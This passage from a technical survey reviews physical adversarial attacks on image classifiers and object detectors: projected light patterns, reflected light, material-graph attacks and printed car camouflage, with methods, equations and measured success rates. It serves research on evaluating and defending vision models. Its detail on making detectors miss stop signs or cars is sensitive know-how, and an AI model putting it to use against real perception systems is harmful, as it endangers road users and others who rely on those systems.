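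The main score is the average accuracy under eight of the attacks at medium strength. The table gives this score for seven classifiers, with all figures in per cent. The $L_\infty$ test allows each colour value to change by up to 4 levels out of 255. An $L_2$ limit caps the square root of the sum of all squared changes.

| Classifier | Trained against | No attack | $L_\infty$ attack | Eight attacks, average | Wood | Gabor |
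|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | nothing | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| ResNet-50 | $L_\infty$, 8 levels | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 23.9 | 1.2 |
| ResNet-50 | $L_2$, size 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 19.4 | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-base | $L_\infty$, 4 levels | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 47.9 | 12.8 |
| ViT-base | $L_\infty$, 4 levels | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 47.2 | 19.5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | nothing | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 34.4 | 23.1 |
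| DINOv2 ViT-large | nothing | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 39.7 | 29.9 |

The ResNet-50 rows offer the cleanest comparison because only the training differs. Training against $L_\infty$ attacks lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by more than 21 points and raised its accuracy under that type of attack from zero to 38.9%. Its accuracy averaged only 10.0% across the eight other attacks. The training raised accuracy by almost 18 points on Wood but hardly at all on Gabor.

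Kaufmann and colleagues recommend $L_2$ training as the stronger baseline because it averaged 13.9% over eight attacks. Its advantage comes entirely from one attack, which alters the compressed data of a JPEG file. The $L_2$ model scored 39.7% on that attack, and the $L_\infty$ model scored 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the $L_2$ model averaged 10.2% and the $L_\infty$ model 10.4%, so the evidence for preferring $L_2$ training against pattern-like attacks is weak.

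Newer networks did much better even without training against attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network, classified no images correctly under the $L_\infty$ attack but averaged 19.2% accuracy under the other eight attacks. On Gabor, it beat both newer models with $L_\infty$ training. The models also differ in size and training data, so the table can't show what caused the difference. It does show that accuracy under an Lp attack is a poor guide to accuracy under other kinds of attack.

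The top score, DINOv2's 27.7%, may be too high. DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained mainly on unlabelled images, kept 15.3% accuracy against PGD on pixels, but its accuracy fell to zero when Kaufmann and colleagues tried AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. The $L_\infty$-trained ResNet-50 lost only about five points in the same test. PGD evidently missed many of DINOv2's errors, and it may have missed some in the benchmark, which also uses PGD.

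Gradients were essential to these attacks. In one comparison, a random search that tried 1,000 settings per image left average accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search reduced it to 7.2%. Engstrom and colleagues had found that search without gradients worked better for rotations and shifts, but those involve only three numbers, and most of these attacks adjust far more.

The optimised patterns transferred only moderately. Attacks built on a ResNet-50 lowered a small vision transformer's accuracy from 78.5% to 60.0%. The same distortions with random settings lowered it to 69.2%, so about half of the drop came from the distortion itself rather than the optimisation.

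Kaufmann and colleagues also checked whether people could still identify the objects. Groups of four raters, deciding by majority vote, labelled 91.2% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 95.4% of the originals. Accuracy was lowest, at 80.2%, for Glitch, an attack that greys the picture and shifts its colours in horizontal bars. The raters' task was easier than picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because they chose from a list of labels and the images came from 200 classes, but the attacks clearly leave most objects recognisable.

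### Putting the graph back on an object

To make a graph attack physical in principle, the attacker has to use the graph's output as a material instead of laying it over a photograph. *MaPa* (2024), a method for painting 3D shapes from a text description, contains nearly the whole chain. DiffMat v2 turns the settings into maps of albedo, normals and roughness, the program wraps these round the shape, and a differentiable renderer produces the picture. With $\theta$ for the settings, $M$ for the maps and $I$ for the rendered image, an attacker would add a classifier and compute

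$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\cdot\frac{\partial I}{\partial M}\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial\theta}$$

*TexPro* (2024), another texturing method, also passes gradients from pixels back to the settings of procedural materials. No published attack on an image classifier appears to have used gradients this way, although the necessary components are available.

An attack through a material graph would probably be weaker than one that paints freely. *MaPa* treats the graph's tight constraints as an advantage because they keep the optimisation stable under strong light and shadow, but they would also leave an attacker fewer patterns to combine. By the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule for random directions, an attack using the leather graph's 127 settings would need a change about 34 times as large as a pixel attack's. The rule is a rough guide at best here, since it describes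 small changes and one graph setting can rearrange a whole pattern.

Optimising the settings of a material graph can turn it into a different material. Hu and colleagues started one optimisation from a leather graph and fitted it to a photograph of scratched potato skin. An attacker who wants the leather to remain leather therefore needs to limit the settings. The ranges that artists use are a reasonable source for these limits, and the same researchers measured them across a database of more than 7,000 graphs. However, those ranges reflect what artists consider useful and may not match how much real leather varies.

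Altering an existing object would also require a graph that reproduces its current surface, which is still difficult to produce. In a doctoral thesis on the problem, Li (2025), the lead author of DiffMat v2, attributes the limited quality of automatically generated graphs partly to a shortage of good training examples. The altered surface would be hard to manufacture too. A printer can reproduce an albedo map approximately, but the normal and roughness maps require fine relief and a polish that varies from point to point, and the graph has no setting that restricts it to surfaces a workshop can make.

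## Modelling a surface's reflectance and changing the light on it

An attacker who cannot reproduce a computed roughness map on a real mug can still project a computed pattern of light onto the unaltered mug. They then need a model of the mug's material only to predict what the camera will record.

In an early attack, *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) did not model the surface. They printed a small photograph of a horse and projected a single coloured pixel onto it. They chose the pixel's position and colour by differential evolution, a gradient-free search that recombines the best trials so far. The classifier's score for "horse" fell from 98% to 22%, but every trial needed a real projection and photograph. That is feasible for the five numbers that set one pixel's position and colour, but not for a whole pattern. Huang and Ling (2020), in *SPAA*, calculate that a pattern of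 256 by 256 pixels would need 196,608 projections and photographs for a single gradient step. With a model of how the surface reflects light, an attacker can compute these photographs instead of taking them.

### Nine numbers for each pixel

The simplest such model comes from Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*. For each position $x$ in the picture, it reads

$$g(x)=V(x)\,z(x)+b(x)$$

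Here $z$ is the red, green and blue light the projector sends to the spot, and $g$ is the colour the camera records. The offset $b$ is the colour contributed by the room's own light. $V$ is a 3 by 3 matrix. Its entry in the green row and red column, for example, is how much the camera's green value rises for each unit of red light from the projector. Entries that mix two colours in this way are rarely zero, because the projector's colours and the camera's colour filters overlap.

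$V$ combines the BRDF, the angle of the surface, the strength of the projector and the sensitivity of the camera into one product. The attacker doesn't need to separate them as long as nothing moves, but unless the surface is matt, $V$ holds for only one camera position. The projector also responds unevenly to the values a computer sends it, so Gnanasambandam and colleagues fit a correction curve. Six photographs of the object under known patterns are enough to estimate the whole model.

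A projector can only add light, so these attacks start from a uniform grey projection, which the pattern can brighten in some places and dim in others. Their visibility figures generally compare the patterned object with the same object under grey projector light. Somebody who saw the projector come on would notice a much larger change than these figures measure.

### Why a red surface cannot turn greener

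Suppose one spot on a deep red mug has these invented values:

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}0.60&0.06&0\\0.03&0.04&0\\0&0&0.03\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}0.20\\0.03\\0.03\end{pmatrix}$$

Under grey light of 0.5 in each channel, the camera records 0.53 red, 0.065 green and 0.045 blue. Suppose that following the classifier's gradient requires 0.05 more green at this spot, with red and blue unchanged. A pixel attack would add it directly. To get it by projection, the attacker solves $V\Delta z=(0,\,0.05,\,0)$ and finds that the green light must rise by 1.35, from 0.5 to 1.85, which exceeds the projector's maximum of 1.

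No other colour of light would help. Even full white light on the spot would raise the camera's green value by only 0.035, while also raising red by 0.33. The attacker can easily change red by 0.05, however, by raising the red light to 0.59 and dimming the green light to 0.43.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues call the set of reachable changes $\Omega$. For one pixel, it is a slanted box whose volume is the determinant of $V$ if $z$ runs from 0 to 1. For the red spot, the volume is 0.0007, so the projector can reach less than a thousandth of the colours the camera can record. For a pale surface whose $V$ has 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the volume is 0.125.

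Each iteration of their attack takes an ordinary PGD step in the camera's colours, works out the light that would produce the new colours, clips that light to what the projector can emit, and recalculates what the camera would see. At the red spot, the step requires green light of 1.85 and red light of 0.365. After clipping, the camera's green value rises by 0.016 and its red value falls by 0.051. The green rise is a third of the intended change, and the unwanted fall in red is about three times as large as that rise, because clipping each channel separately doesn't find the nearest reachable colour. The attacks described below avoid this by following the gradient through the model back to the projected light, where the weak green response gives green light a small gradient.

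### Four objects and a book

Gnanasambandam and colleagues tested the method on a cardigan, a basketball, a mug and a teddy bear. They ran 16 attacks on each object, one for every combination of four wrong target classes, two classifiers (VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and two kinds of limit on the change. In photographs of the objects, all 16 attacks worked on the cardigan, 8 on the basketball, 4 on the mug and 3 on the teddy bear, or 31 of 64 in total.

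Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute these differences to optics. They expect rough surfaces and fabrics to be easy to attack, because $V$ is then easy to invert, and shiny or strongly coloured surfaces to be hard. The cardigan and the mug fit this explanation, but the teddy bear, which is presumably also fabric, was the hardest of the four. The distance between the object's class and the target class probably matters too, and the experiment did not vary surface and class separately.

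A second test gives better evidence that the surface model matters. The researchers tried to make the classifier label a book as each of 15 target classes, once with a separate $V$ for every pixel and once with a single colour correction for the whole scene, the method used in an earlier attack on face recognition. The per-pixel version succeeded for 10 classes, including all 3 for which the single correction worked.

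The changes were small on average, between about 3 and 6 levels out of 255 in the main examples, but people could still see them. Gnanasambandam and colleagues say that the attack can't be made unnoticeable, because the pattern has to be strong enough to survive the losses on the way to the camera.

### A network that predicts the photograph

Huang and Ling wanted patterns that people would be less likely to notice. They trained a neural network, PCNet, to predict the photograph that a given projection will produce. One part learns where each projector pixel lands in the camera's picture, and another learns the colours. PCNet also takes as input a photograph of the scene under grey light and a mask of the areas the projector lights directly. It has no explicit albedo or roughness, and it needs 500 pattern-photograph pairs for each new scene.

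With this network, the attack uses the chain rule from the first section, except that $m$ is now a value in the projected pattern. At each step, the program strengthens the attack if the wrong class scores below 0.9 on the predicted photograph or the visible change is still smaller than a chosen threshold. Otherwise, it makes the pattern less visible. Requiring a high score in simulation leaves a margin for prediction errors. It also means success in simulation is largely built into the method, so the share of attacks that still work when photographed is the informative figure.

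The researchers photographed 13 scenes and attacked three classifiers, with ten target classes for each scene. The table shows how often the classifiers assigned the photograph to the target class. $\Delta E$ measures colour difference and is designed to match human vision. A value of about 1 is close to the smallest difference people can notice.

| Method and threshold | Inception v3 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | Average $\Delta E$ |
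|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCNet, 5 | 41.5% | 73.1% | 69.2% | 2.7 |
| PCNet, 7 | 67.7% | 92.3% | 83.1% | 3.3 |
| PCNet, 9 | 76.2% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 4.0 |
| PCNet, 11 | 76.9% | 97.7% | 94.6% | 4.7 |
| Pixel attack, then projection | 20.0% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 2.8 |
| One coloured square | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.4 |

When any wrong answer counted, PCNet's patterns succeeded on every scene at thresholds of 7 and above. The coloured square, an enlarged version of Nichols and Jasper's attack, caused a wrong answer in only one to three of the 13 scenes, depending on the classifier.

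In the fifth row, the most instructive comparison, the attacker first computes a pixel attack on the photograph and then looks for a projection that would reproduce it. This succeeded about half as often as PCNet did at its lowest setting, with about the same visibility. In one scene, the pixel attack put part of its pattern in the shadow of a bucket, where no projected light could reach. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two-step method used a different network that did not account for blocked light, but it supports including the surface model in the optimisation instead of applying it afterwards.

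On 200 test patterns, PCNet's predicted photographs differed from the real ones by an average $\Delta E$ of 3.1, which is as large as the whole change that a successful attack made. Those test patterns were colourful and probably harder to predict than the faint attack patterns, so the error during an attack may be smaller. Huang and Ling acknowledge visible discrepancies between simulated and real attacks, and also list sensitivity to the surrounding light as a limitation.

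### Several classifiers and a moving camera

PCNet learns one scene from one camera position, and each of its patterns targets one classifier. *CAPAA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) kept the same network but optimised a single pattern against three classifiers by adding up their losses. It also concentrated the pattern on the parts of the picture that the classifiers relied on most, because patterns on the background tend to disappear behind the object or leave the frame when the camera moves.

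They photographed ten scenes from seven camera settings: the original, turns of 15 and 30 degrees to either side, and two changes of focal length. The joint pattern caused a wrong answer in 82.0% of cases, against 64.7% for Huang and Ling's method, even though the older method could use a separate pattern for each classifier. At the loosest setting, the average $\Delta E$ was 3.8 for the joint pattern and 4.6 for the older ones.

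Nearly all of the gain in success came from attacking the classifiers together. The joint attack still succeeded 82.0% of the time without concentrating the pattern on important regions, while attacking one classifier at a time with that concentration succeeded 61.8% of the time. Concentrating the pattern mainly made it less visible. A pattern that has to work on three networks apparently relies less on the quirks of one network as seen from one position, so it also remains more effective when the camera changes.

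Li and colleagues' term for the attack, "classifier-agnostic", describes its effect on the three classifiers used to make it. On four others, the success rate ranged from 29% for a Swin transformer to 58% for MobileNetV3, only two to four points above the older method. Li and colleagues also say the attack does not fully handle changes of camera position, because they still optimise it from only one position.

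### Fitting albedo and roughness to the scene

To optimise for several positions, the attacker has to predict how the patterned object looks from each of them, which a model tied to one camera cannot do. In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) replaced PCNet with a physical description of the scene, built from thousands of small flat Gaussians. These are soft-edged spots that make up the visible surfaces, each with its own position, albedo and roughness. A BRDF gives the amount of the projector's light that each Gaussian reflects towards a given camera, and a separate term adds the room's light and light that bounces between surfaces. *VIPA* models the material more explicitly than the other attacks in this section, but it keeps the fitted albedo and roughness fixed and optimises only the projected pattern.

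Han and colleagues fitted each scene from 18 viewpoints and averaged the attack's loss over the same 18, much as EOT averages over sampled views. They then photographed five scenes, including an envelope and a jersey, from 20 new viewpoints each. The classifiers were Inception v3, a vision transformer and ConvNeXt V2. The last two are newer designs than those in the earlier tests.

Classifiers mislabelled the photographs in 74.9% of cases and gave the intended wrong label in 32.0%. The figures were 56.9% and 18.8% for Li and colleagues' method, and 58.3% and 7.2% for Huang and Ling's. The average $\Delta E$ was about 1.6 for the new patterns and between 1.6 and 1.9 for the older two methods, so stronger patterns do not explain the new method's higher success rates. When any wrong label counted, Li and colleagues' method had previously led Huang and Ling's by 17 points, but in this test it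 was slightly behind. Bingyao Huang is an author of all three papers, and each method did best in its own paper, so an independent comparison would be useful.

A further experiment on three new scenes varied the number of viewpoints in the optimisation:

| Viewpoints | Any wrong answer | Intended wrong answer | $\Delta E$, any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% | 1.45 |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% | 1.53 |
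| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% | 1.56 |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% | 1.59 |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% | 1.62 |

With one viewpoint, the method did about as well as the two older methods had in the main test, although the scenes differed. The BRDF model therefore seems to help mostly by predicting the object's appearance from many positions, and less by predicting any single photograph better. Success was still rising at 18 viewpoints, where it reached 90.9%. The main test had a success rate of only 74.9% with the same number of viewpoints, so the results depend heavily on the choice of a few objects.

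None of the methods could get a classifier to label a teddy bear as "sunscreen", which Han and colleagues attribute to how little the two classes have in common. The object also has to stay still from the first calibration photograph until the attack, because even a slight movement shifts the pattern away from the places it was computed for.

### Reflected light and search without gradients

Two other attacks use a single patch of reflected light and have no model of the surface. *RFLA* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes the patch as a simple shape drawn inside a circle. A triangle needs nine numbers, which set its position, size, angles, colour and opacity. *RFLA* finds them with particle swarm optimisation, in which many trial solutions move towards the best ones found so far. *Adversarial Catoptric Light* (AdvCL; Hu and Shi, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates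 the better trials. Both searches need only the classifier's answers and scores, so the attacks are black-box. Search is practical here because each attack has very few numbers to choose.

When edited into image files, Wang and colleagues' rectangles, pentagons and hexagons fooled each of six ImageNet classifiers at least about 99% of the time. For the physical test, Wang and colleagues shone the chosen patches on prints of six photographs and took 48 pictures with sunlight and 48 with a flashlight. The success rate was 81.25% with sunlight and 87.5% with a flashlight. AdvCL's triangles fooled ResNet-50 on 87.9% of image files. In physical tests, the triangles succeeded on all 30 indoor samples, which included a plastic bag and a street sign, and on 83.5% of 103 outdoor samples, all of street signs.

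These success rates look higher than those of the projector attacks, but the tests were much easier. Any wrong answer counted as a success, and neither attack had to keep the patch faint. Wang and colleagues allowed it an opacity of up to 0.7, so in the image file it could replace most of the colour underneath. Hu and Shi rely on people ignoring the patch because it looks like an ordinary reflection. They illustrate this with pictures but did not test it on people.

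The tests on image files also allowed changes that light cannot make. At an opacity of 0.7, a pure blue patch would lower the red value of a white wall from 1 to 0.3, but shining blue light on a real wall doesn't remove any red. Hu and Shi also tried a black patch, which succeeded on 73.9% of images, and they note that no such light can exist. In their control test, random triangles of the same intensity fooled ResNet-50 on 79.9% of images, so the search added only eight percentage points. Most of AdvCL's digital success rate therefore comes from these classifiers' weakness to large coloured shapes, wherever they are placed. The physical tests used real light, so their patches were physically possible, but a comparison with randomly placed light would be needed to tell how much the search contributed there.

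### Surfaces and light levels that defeat the attacks

A dark surface makes every entry of $V$ small, so no colour can be achieved, not just green. Han and colleagues also found that a basketball with dark brown and black areas reflected too little light for their method to estimate its reflectance, and that its outline merged with its own shadows. The basketball that Gnanasambandam and colleagues used responded well to projected light, so a ball's colour evidently matters more than its shape or material.

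Shiny surfaces cause a different problem: most camera positions receive little of the pattern, while a camera in the mirror direction receives a highlight bright enough to saturate its pixels. Gnanasambandam and colleagues give a shiny apple as an example of a hard object. Leafy plants are hard because their leaves block the projector's light and hide one another, causing gaps in the reconstruction.

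The room's light matters as much as the surface. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *SLAP*, measured the effect of this light by projecting patterns onto a stop sign at five light levels. They tested two traffic-sign classifiers, Lisa-CNN and Gtsrb-CNN, and two object detectors. Their surface model is a small network that predicts the colour in the camera from the colours of the sign and the projected light. The projector could produce only shades of red on the red part of the sign, as with the mug, while the white letters could also turn bluish.

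In a dimly lit room (120 lux), both classifiers failed to recognise the sign in more than 99% of video frames. At 300 lux, the attack was much less effective against Gtsrb-CNN, but Lisa-CNN was still vulnerable. At 600 lux, the attack was clearly weaker against both. It also weakened against the two detectors as the light increased, and it was less effective against Mask R-CNN than against the other detector at every light level.

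The limit already appeared in the simulation, before the researchers projected any finished pattern onto the sign. For Gtsrb-CNN, the loss, which the attacker was trying to reduce to zero, ended at 0.01 at 120 lux but at 9.12 at 600 lux, where the search could no longer find a good pattern. This was partly because the camera set its exposure automatically. As the room grew brighter, the exposure time fell from 33 to 9 milliseconds, and the camera recorded only about a quarter as much of the projected light. In the model, $V$ shrank while $b$ kept its share of the picture.

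Direct sun is far brighter than this range. Lovisotto and colleagues put a sunny day at about 18,000 lux and the projected white light on their sign at roughly 800 lux. The projector would supply about 4% of the light, and a pattern within that 4% would be hard to tell from camera noise. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by reflecting sunlight, so the light they add brightens with the surroundings, but they expect their attack to fail in fog and rain. Hu and Shi designed theirs for low light.

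## Why rendered attacks weaken in front of a camera

In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images on paper, photographed the prints and found that many of them still fooled a classifier. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, credit them with first showing that a digital attack can survive printing. But a flat sheet is an easy case, because all of it faces the camera at nearly the same angle and receives nearly the same light. A pattern on a 3D object can fail in more ways. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, list distortion of the pattern's shape, changes in lighting and distance, and the limits of cameras as problems.

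Most of the detailed evidence on these losses in attack strength comes from attacks on object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. Most of those attacks repaint cars. The evidence is still relevant to classifiers because light, ink and lenses alter a picture before it reaches any network, but the size of each loss may differ.

### Where the contrast goes

Let $m$ be the pattern that an attacker computes and $c$ the light and viewpoint that the attacker assumes. The renderer predicts the image $r(m,c)$, while a photograph of the finished object is

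$$I_{\text{photo}}=k\big(R(q(m),\,c')\big)$$

- $q$ turns the computed pattern into what a printer or painter can make.
- $R$ is the way light really reflects from the surface, which the renderer's formula $r$ approximates.
- $c'$ is the actual light and viewpoint.
- $k$ is the camera, including its lens and its processing.

Suppose a pattern on a mug has two neighbouring stripes with albedos of 0.80 and 0.20, under light that gives a white matt surface a brightness of 1. The table shows how some invented but plausible changes affect the stripes.

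| Change | Pale stripe | Dark stripe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the rendered pattern) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| The ink reaches only 0.70 and 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| The glaze reflects a window, which adds 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| The mug turns and receives half the lamp's light | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| The camera moves back, and each pixel takes a quarter of its light from the other stripe | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

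The ink, the dimmer light and the distance together shrink the difference in brightness between the stripes to less than a fifth of what was planned. The reflected window doesn't change this difference, because it brightens both stripes equally. A longer camera exposure would restore some of the lost difference.

A better model of gloss can give limited help to an attacker who changes only the paint. Athalye and colleagues write the picture of a painted object as $Mx+b$, where $x$ is the paint and gloss is part of $b$, which does not depend on $x$. If the attacker's estimate of the roughness is wrong, the picture shifts but the pattern keeps its contrast, unless a highlight saturates the pixels. The shift can still matter, because the network's gradients are different for the shifted picture. An attacker who changes the roughness is worse off, because the error then affects the quantity used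 for the attack.

### Patterns added after rendering

Some attacks weaken while still in simulation. Game engines such as Unreal provide no gradients, so researchers often put a plain green placeholder on the object, render the scene, and then paste the pattern over the placeholder. The pasted pattern has no shading and may be misaligned by a few pixels from one frame to the next. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) criticises the related practice of simulating new conditions by editing the finished image. According to its abstract, such edits do not fully account for the object's shape or how light strikes it.

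Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, illustrate the problem with a pattern that stops working once the simulator lights it. Their software, UNDREAM, keeps the pattern in the scene throughout the optimisation:

1. Unreal draws the scene with the current pattern on the object.
2. The attacked model processes the pictures, and the program computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel.
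3. Mitsuba, which holds a copy of the object and camera for each frame, converts the pixel gradients into gradients for the texture.
4. The program adjusts the texture and returns it to Unreal.

For a texture $x$, the update therefore combines two renderers:

$$\Delta x\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\partial I_{\text{Mitsuba}}}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_{\text{Unreal}}}$$

The attack computes the loss on Unreal's realistic image but takes the image gradient from Mitsuba's simpler one. If Mitsuba's light were twice as bright as Unreal's, the gradient would be twice as large as it should be but keep its sign, so a method that uses only signs would take the same step. A shadow that exists only in Unreal would do more harm, because the attack would change spots there that hardly affect the image.

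Against DETR, a transformer-based detector, the attack reduced correct labels from 100% to 9.5% and the detection score from 100% to 6.9%. Phute and colleagues put no limit on the pattern and tested it only in simulation. They also give no comparable score for pasted patterns, so the experiment shows that an attack can work under simulated light but doesn't measure how much pasting weakens it.

### Objects missed without an attack

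*ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026), the successor to UNDREAM, tests attacks under many more conditions. It combines ten objects, each in its own scene, with nine weather conditions, five camera paths, four attack algorithms and three detectors. The weather conditions are clear skies at noon, dusk and night, and three strengths each of rain and fog. Of the 5,400 possible combinations, the researchers ran 100, chosen by Latin hypercube sampling so that every setting of each factor appears about equally often. The sample is good enough to compare averages for one factor at a time but too small to show how factors interact.

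In 14 of the 100 combinations, the detector missed the object even without an attack. A plain success rate, the share of pictures in which the detector misses the attacked object, would count all 14 as successes. Suppose a detector misses a car in 40 of 100 foggy pictures, and in 70 once the car has an adversarial pattern. The plain success rate is 70%. But if the pattern never makes a missed car visible to the detector, it caused only 30 of those misses. The detector found the car without the pattern in 60 pictures, so the useful figure is 30 out of 60, or 50%.

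Phute and colleagues excluded the 14 combinations and counted 40 successes among the other 86, or 46.5%. Counting the 14 as successes would have raised the rate to 54%. They score detectors by average precision, which is 1 if the detector finds every object without false alarms and 0 if it finds none. A detection counts only if the overlap between its box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. They prefer this score to a success rate, but an object that the detector always misses also scores zero, so a test without the attack is still needed to tell whether the attack caused the miss. Success rates for classifiers usually leave out inputs that the model got wrong before the attack. In a physical test, leaving them out works only if the testers also photograph the unaltered object in the same light from the same place.

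An attack counted as successful if it pushed the precision below 0.5. The patterns could change each colour value by up to half of its range, so a success rate of 46.5% is fairly low. Success depended most on the object, with attacks succeeding in all 8 tests on traffic lights and in none of 10 on fire hydrants. Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise hydrants and pedestrians mainly by their outlines, which paint does not change, but they note that the simulator applies textures differently to different objects, so the same limit on colour changes does not have the same effect on each. The camera path had the second-largest effect, with success falling from 78% for a stationary raised camera to 20% for one that flew over the object.

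Weather made no significant difference, but the attacker optimised each pattern in the same weather in which the detector then saw it. A real car's paint stays the same when the weather changes, and this result doesn't show whether the attack would still work then.

### Fixed patterns in changing weather

In a second experiment with ALLUDE, Phute and colleagues put three published camouflages, unchanged, on a simulated Audi and tested them against DETR. CAMOU, the oldest, was optimised against the detector Mask R-CNN using a network that imitated a simulator. FCA covers the whole car, and *RAUCA* (2024) uses a neural renderer that reproduces lighting and weather. Both were optimised against YOLOv3, an older detector. The table gives DETR's average precision, so lower values mean a stronger attack. The weather columns use one stationary raised camera, and the last two columns use a moving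 camera at noon in clear weather.

| Car's surface | Clear noon | Night | Light rain | Light fog | Heavy fog | Flyover | Wide circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| CAMOU | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
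| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| ALLUDE's own pattern | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

Moving cameras weakened every attack. The paper's abstract reports that diverse weather did too, but RAUCA hid the car completely in all nine kinds of weather. CAMOU and FCA did not simply get worse in bad weather, since both failed at clear noon and succeeded at night.

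The random-noise results explain much of this. At night, DETR always found the ordinary car but never the one covered in noise, so CAMOU's success in the dark may have nothing to do with its optimisation. A test without an attack cannot reveal this, because it only shows that the detector can find an ordinary car. RAUCA's results at noon and in light fog are more convincing, because noise had no effect in those conditions.

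Many values are exactly 0 or 1, probably because the stationary camera supplied 48 frames of almost the same view. ALLUDE's own pattern, optimised from that one viewpoint at noon, worked in every weather but hardly at all from a distant circling camera. Over the four camera paths not used in the weather tests, the average precision was 0.71 for this pattern and 0.46 for RAUCA, compared with 0.81 for random noise and 0.96 for ordinary paint. In these tests, changing the viewpoint weakened the strong patterns more than changing the weather did. The published patterns were also tested on a detector that their designers had not used, so their failures combine the effects of new conditions and a new model. All the tests took place in Unreal, so none of the losses came from printing or a real camera.

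### Material values fitted in advance

A better description of the surface might recover some of the loss, but a single picture can't fully confirm that the description is right. Suppose a spot on a mug has a brightness of 0.50. It could be matt with an albedo of 0.50, or it could have an albedo of 0.40 and reflect another 0.10 from a window. Both descriptions match the picture exactly, so an error would appear only after the attacker repaints the spot. If the new paint has an albedo of 0.10, the brightness would be 0.10 under the first description and 0.20 under the second.

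*UniTexture*, the attack on robot policies that fits its light and material values and then freezes them, includes a rare measurement of how much a renderer's errors matter by themselves. It passes the object's original texture through the fitted renderer and pastes the result into the simulator's pictures. Across eight combinations of robot policy, object and set of tasks, the robots succeeded in an average of 90.0% of trials with untouched pictures and 87.8% with the re-rendered original texture. Random noise reduced success to 81.1% and the adversarial texture to 48.4%.

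The mismatch between renderer and simulator therefore accounted for about 2 points of the nearly 42-point fall. With the original texture, re-rendering still noticeably shifted the robots' commanded movement in the attacker's chosen direction in 17% to 39% of steps, but this rarely changed the outcome.

The experiment doesn't show that the fitting made the attack stronger, because the researchers did not run an attack with unfitted values and they tested the adversarial texture through the same renderer that produced it. The test by Chen and colleagues gives better evidence that such errors matter, since mismatched lighting weakened the attack.

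### Relightable Gaussians

*R-PGA* uses a fuller material model and tests the result with photographs. Like the projector attack *VIPA*, it builds on Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as soft-edged blobs. In the ordinary version, each blob's colour varies with the viewing direction. That colour combines the paint's own colour with lighting and highlights, so it is a poor guide to what paint to use.

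*R-PGA* replaces this colour with an albedo, a roughness, a metalness and a surface normal, and computes the blob's appearance from the rendering equation. The lighting combines an environment map, which records the light arriving from every direction, with an approximate term for light that has bounced off a surface. Swapping the map relights the object, so the attack can optimise the albedo for many kinds of light while the other properties stay fixed. The researchers first tried to fit materials for the whole scene, but the reconstruction failed because too few pictures covered the scene's edges. They instead model only the car this way and use an image-translation network to adapt the background to each new light.

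*R-PGA* also changes how the attack samples its conditions. EOT usually treats all views and lights alike, so easy ones can drown out hard ones. *R-PGA* divides the conditions into bins and keeps a difficulty score $s_i$ for each, a running average of how well the detector still finds the car. It draws bin $i$ with probability

$$P_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The researchers used $\tau=1$, so three bins with scores of 3, 2 and 1 would receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the samples. If the scores equalled the current losses $L_i$, sampling this way would be equivalent to minimising $\tau\log\sum_i e^{L_i/\tau}$, a smooth approximation of the largest loss. The scores lag behind the losses, so the equivalence that the paper proves holds only approximately in practice.

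In simulation, the researchers captured 4,320 images of each camouflaged car from many directions, under six combinations of weather and light. Average precision, averaged over six detectors, was 0.613 for the ordinary car and 0.068 with *R-PGA*. The next best method, RAUCA-E2E, lowered it to 0.133, so *R-PGA* led by 6.56 points. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) designed RAUCA-E2E because earlier renderers missed effects of the environment or placed textures inaccurately on the car. For the physical test, the researchers put printed stickers on a 1:24-scale toy Audi and took about 1,200 photographs for each method. The paper reports a lead of 6.12 points over RAUCA-E2E in this test, but another method, ACTIVE, did better than RAUCA-E2E, so the lead over the best competitor was 4.43 points.

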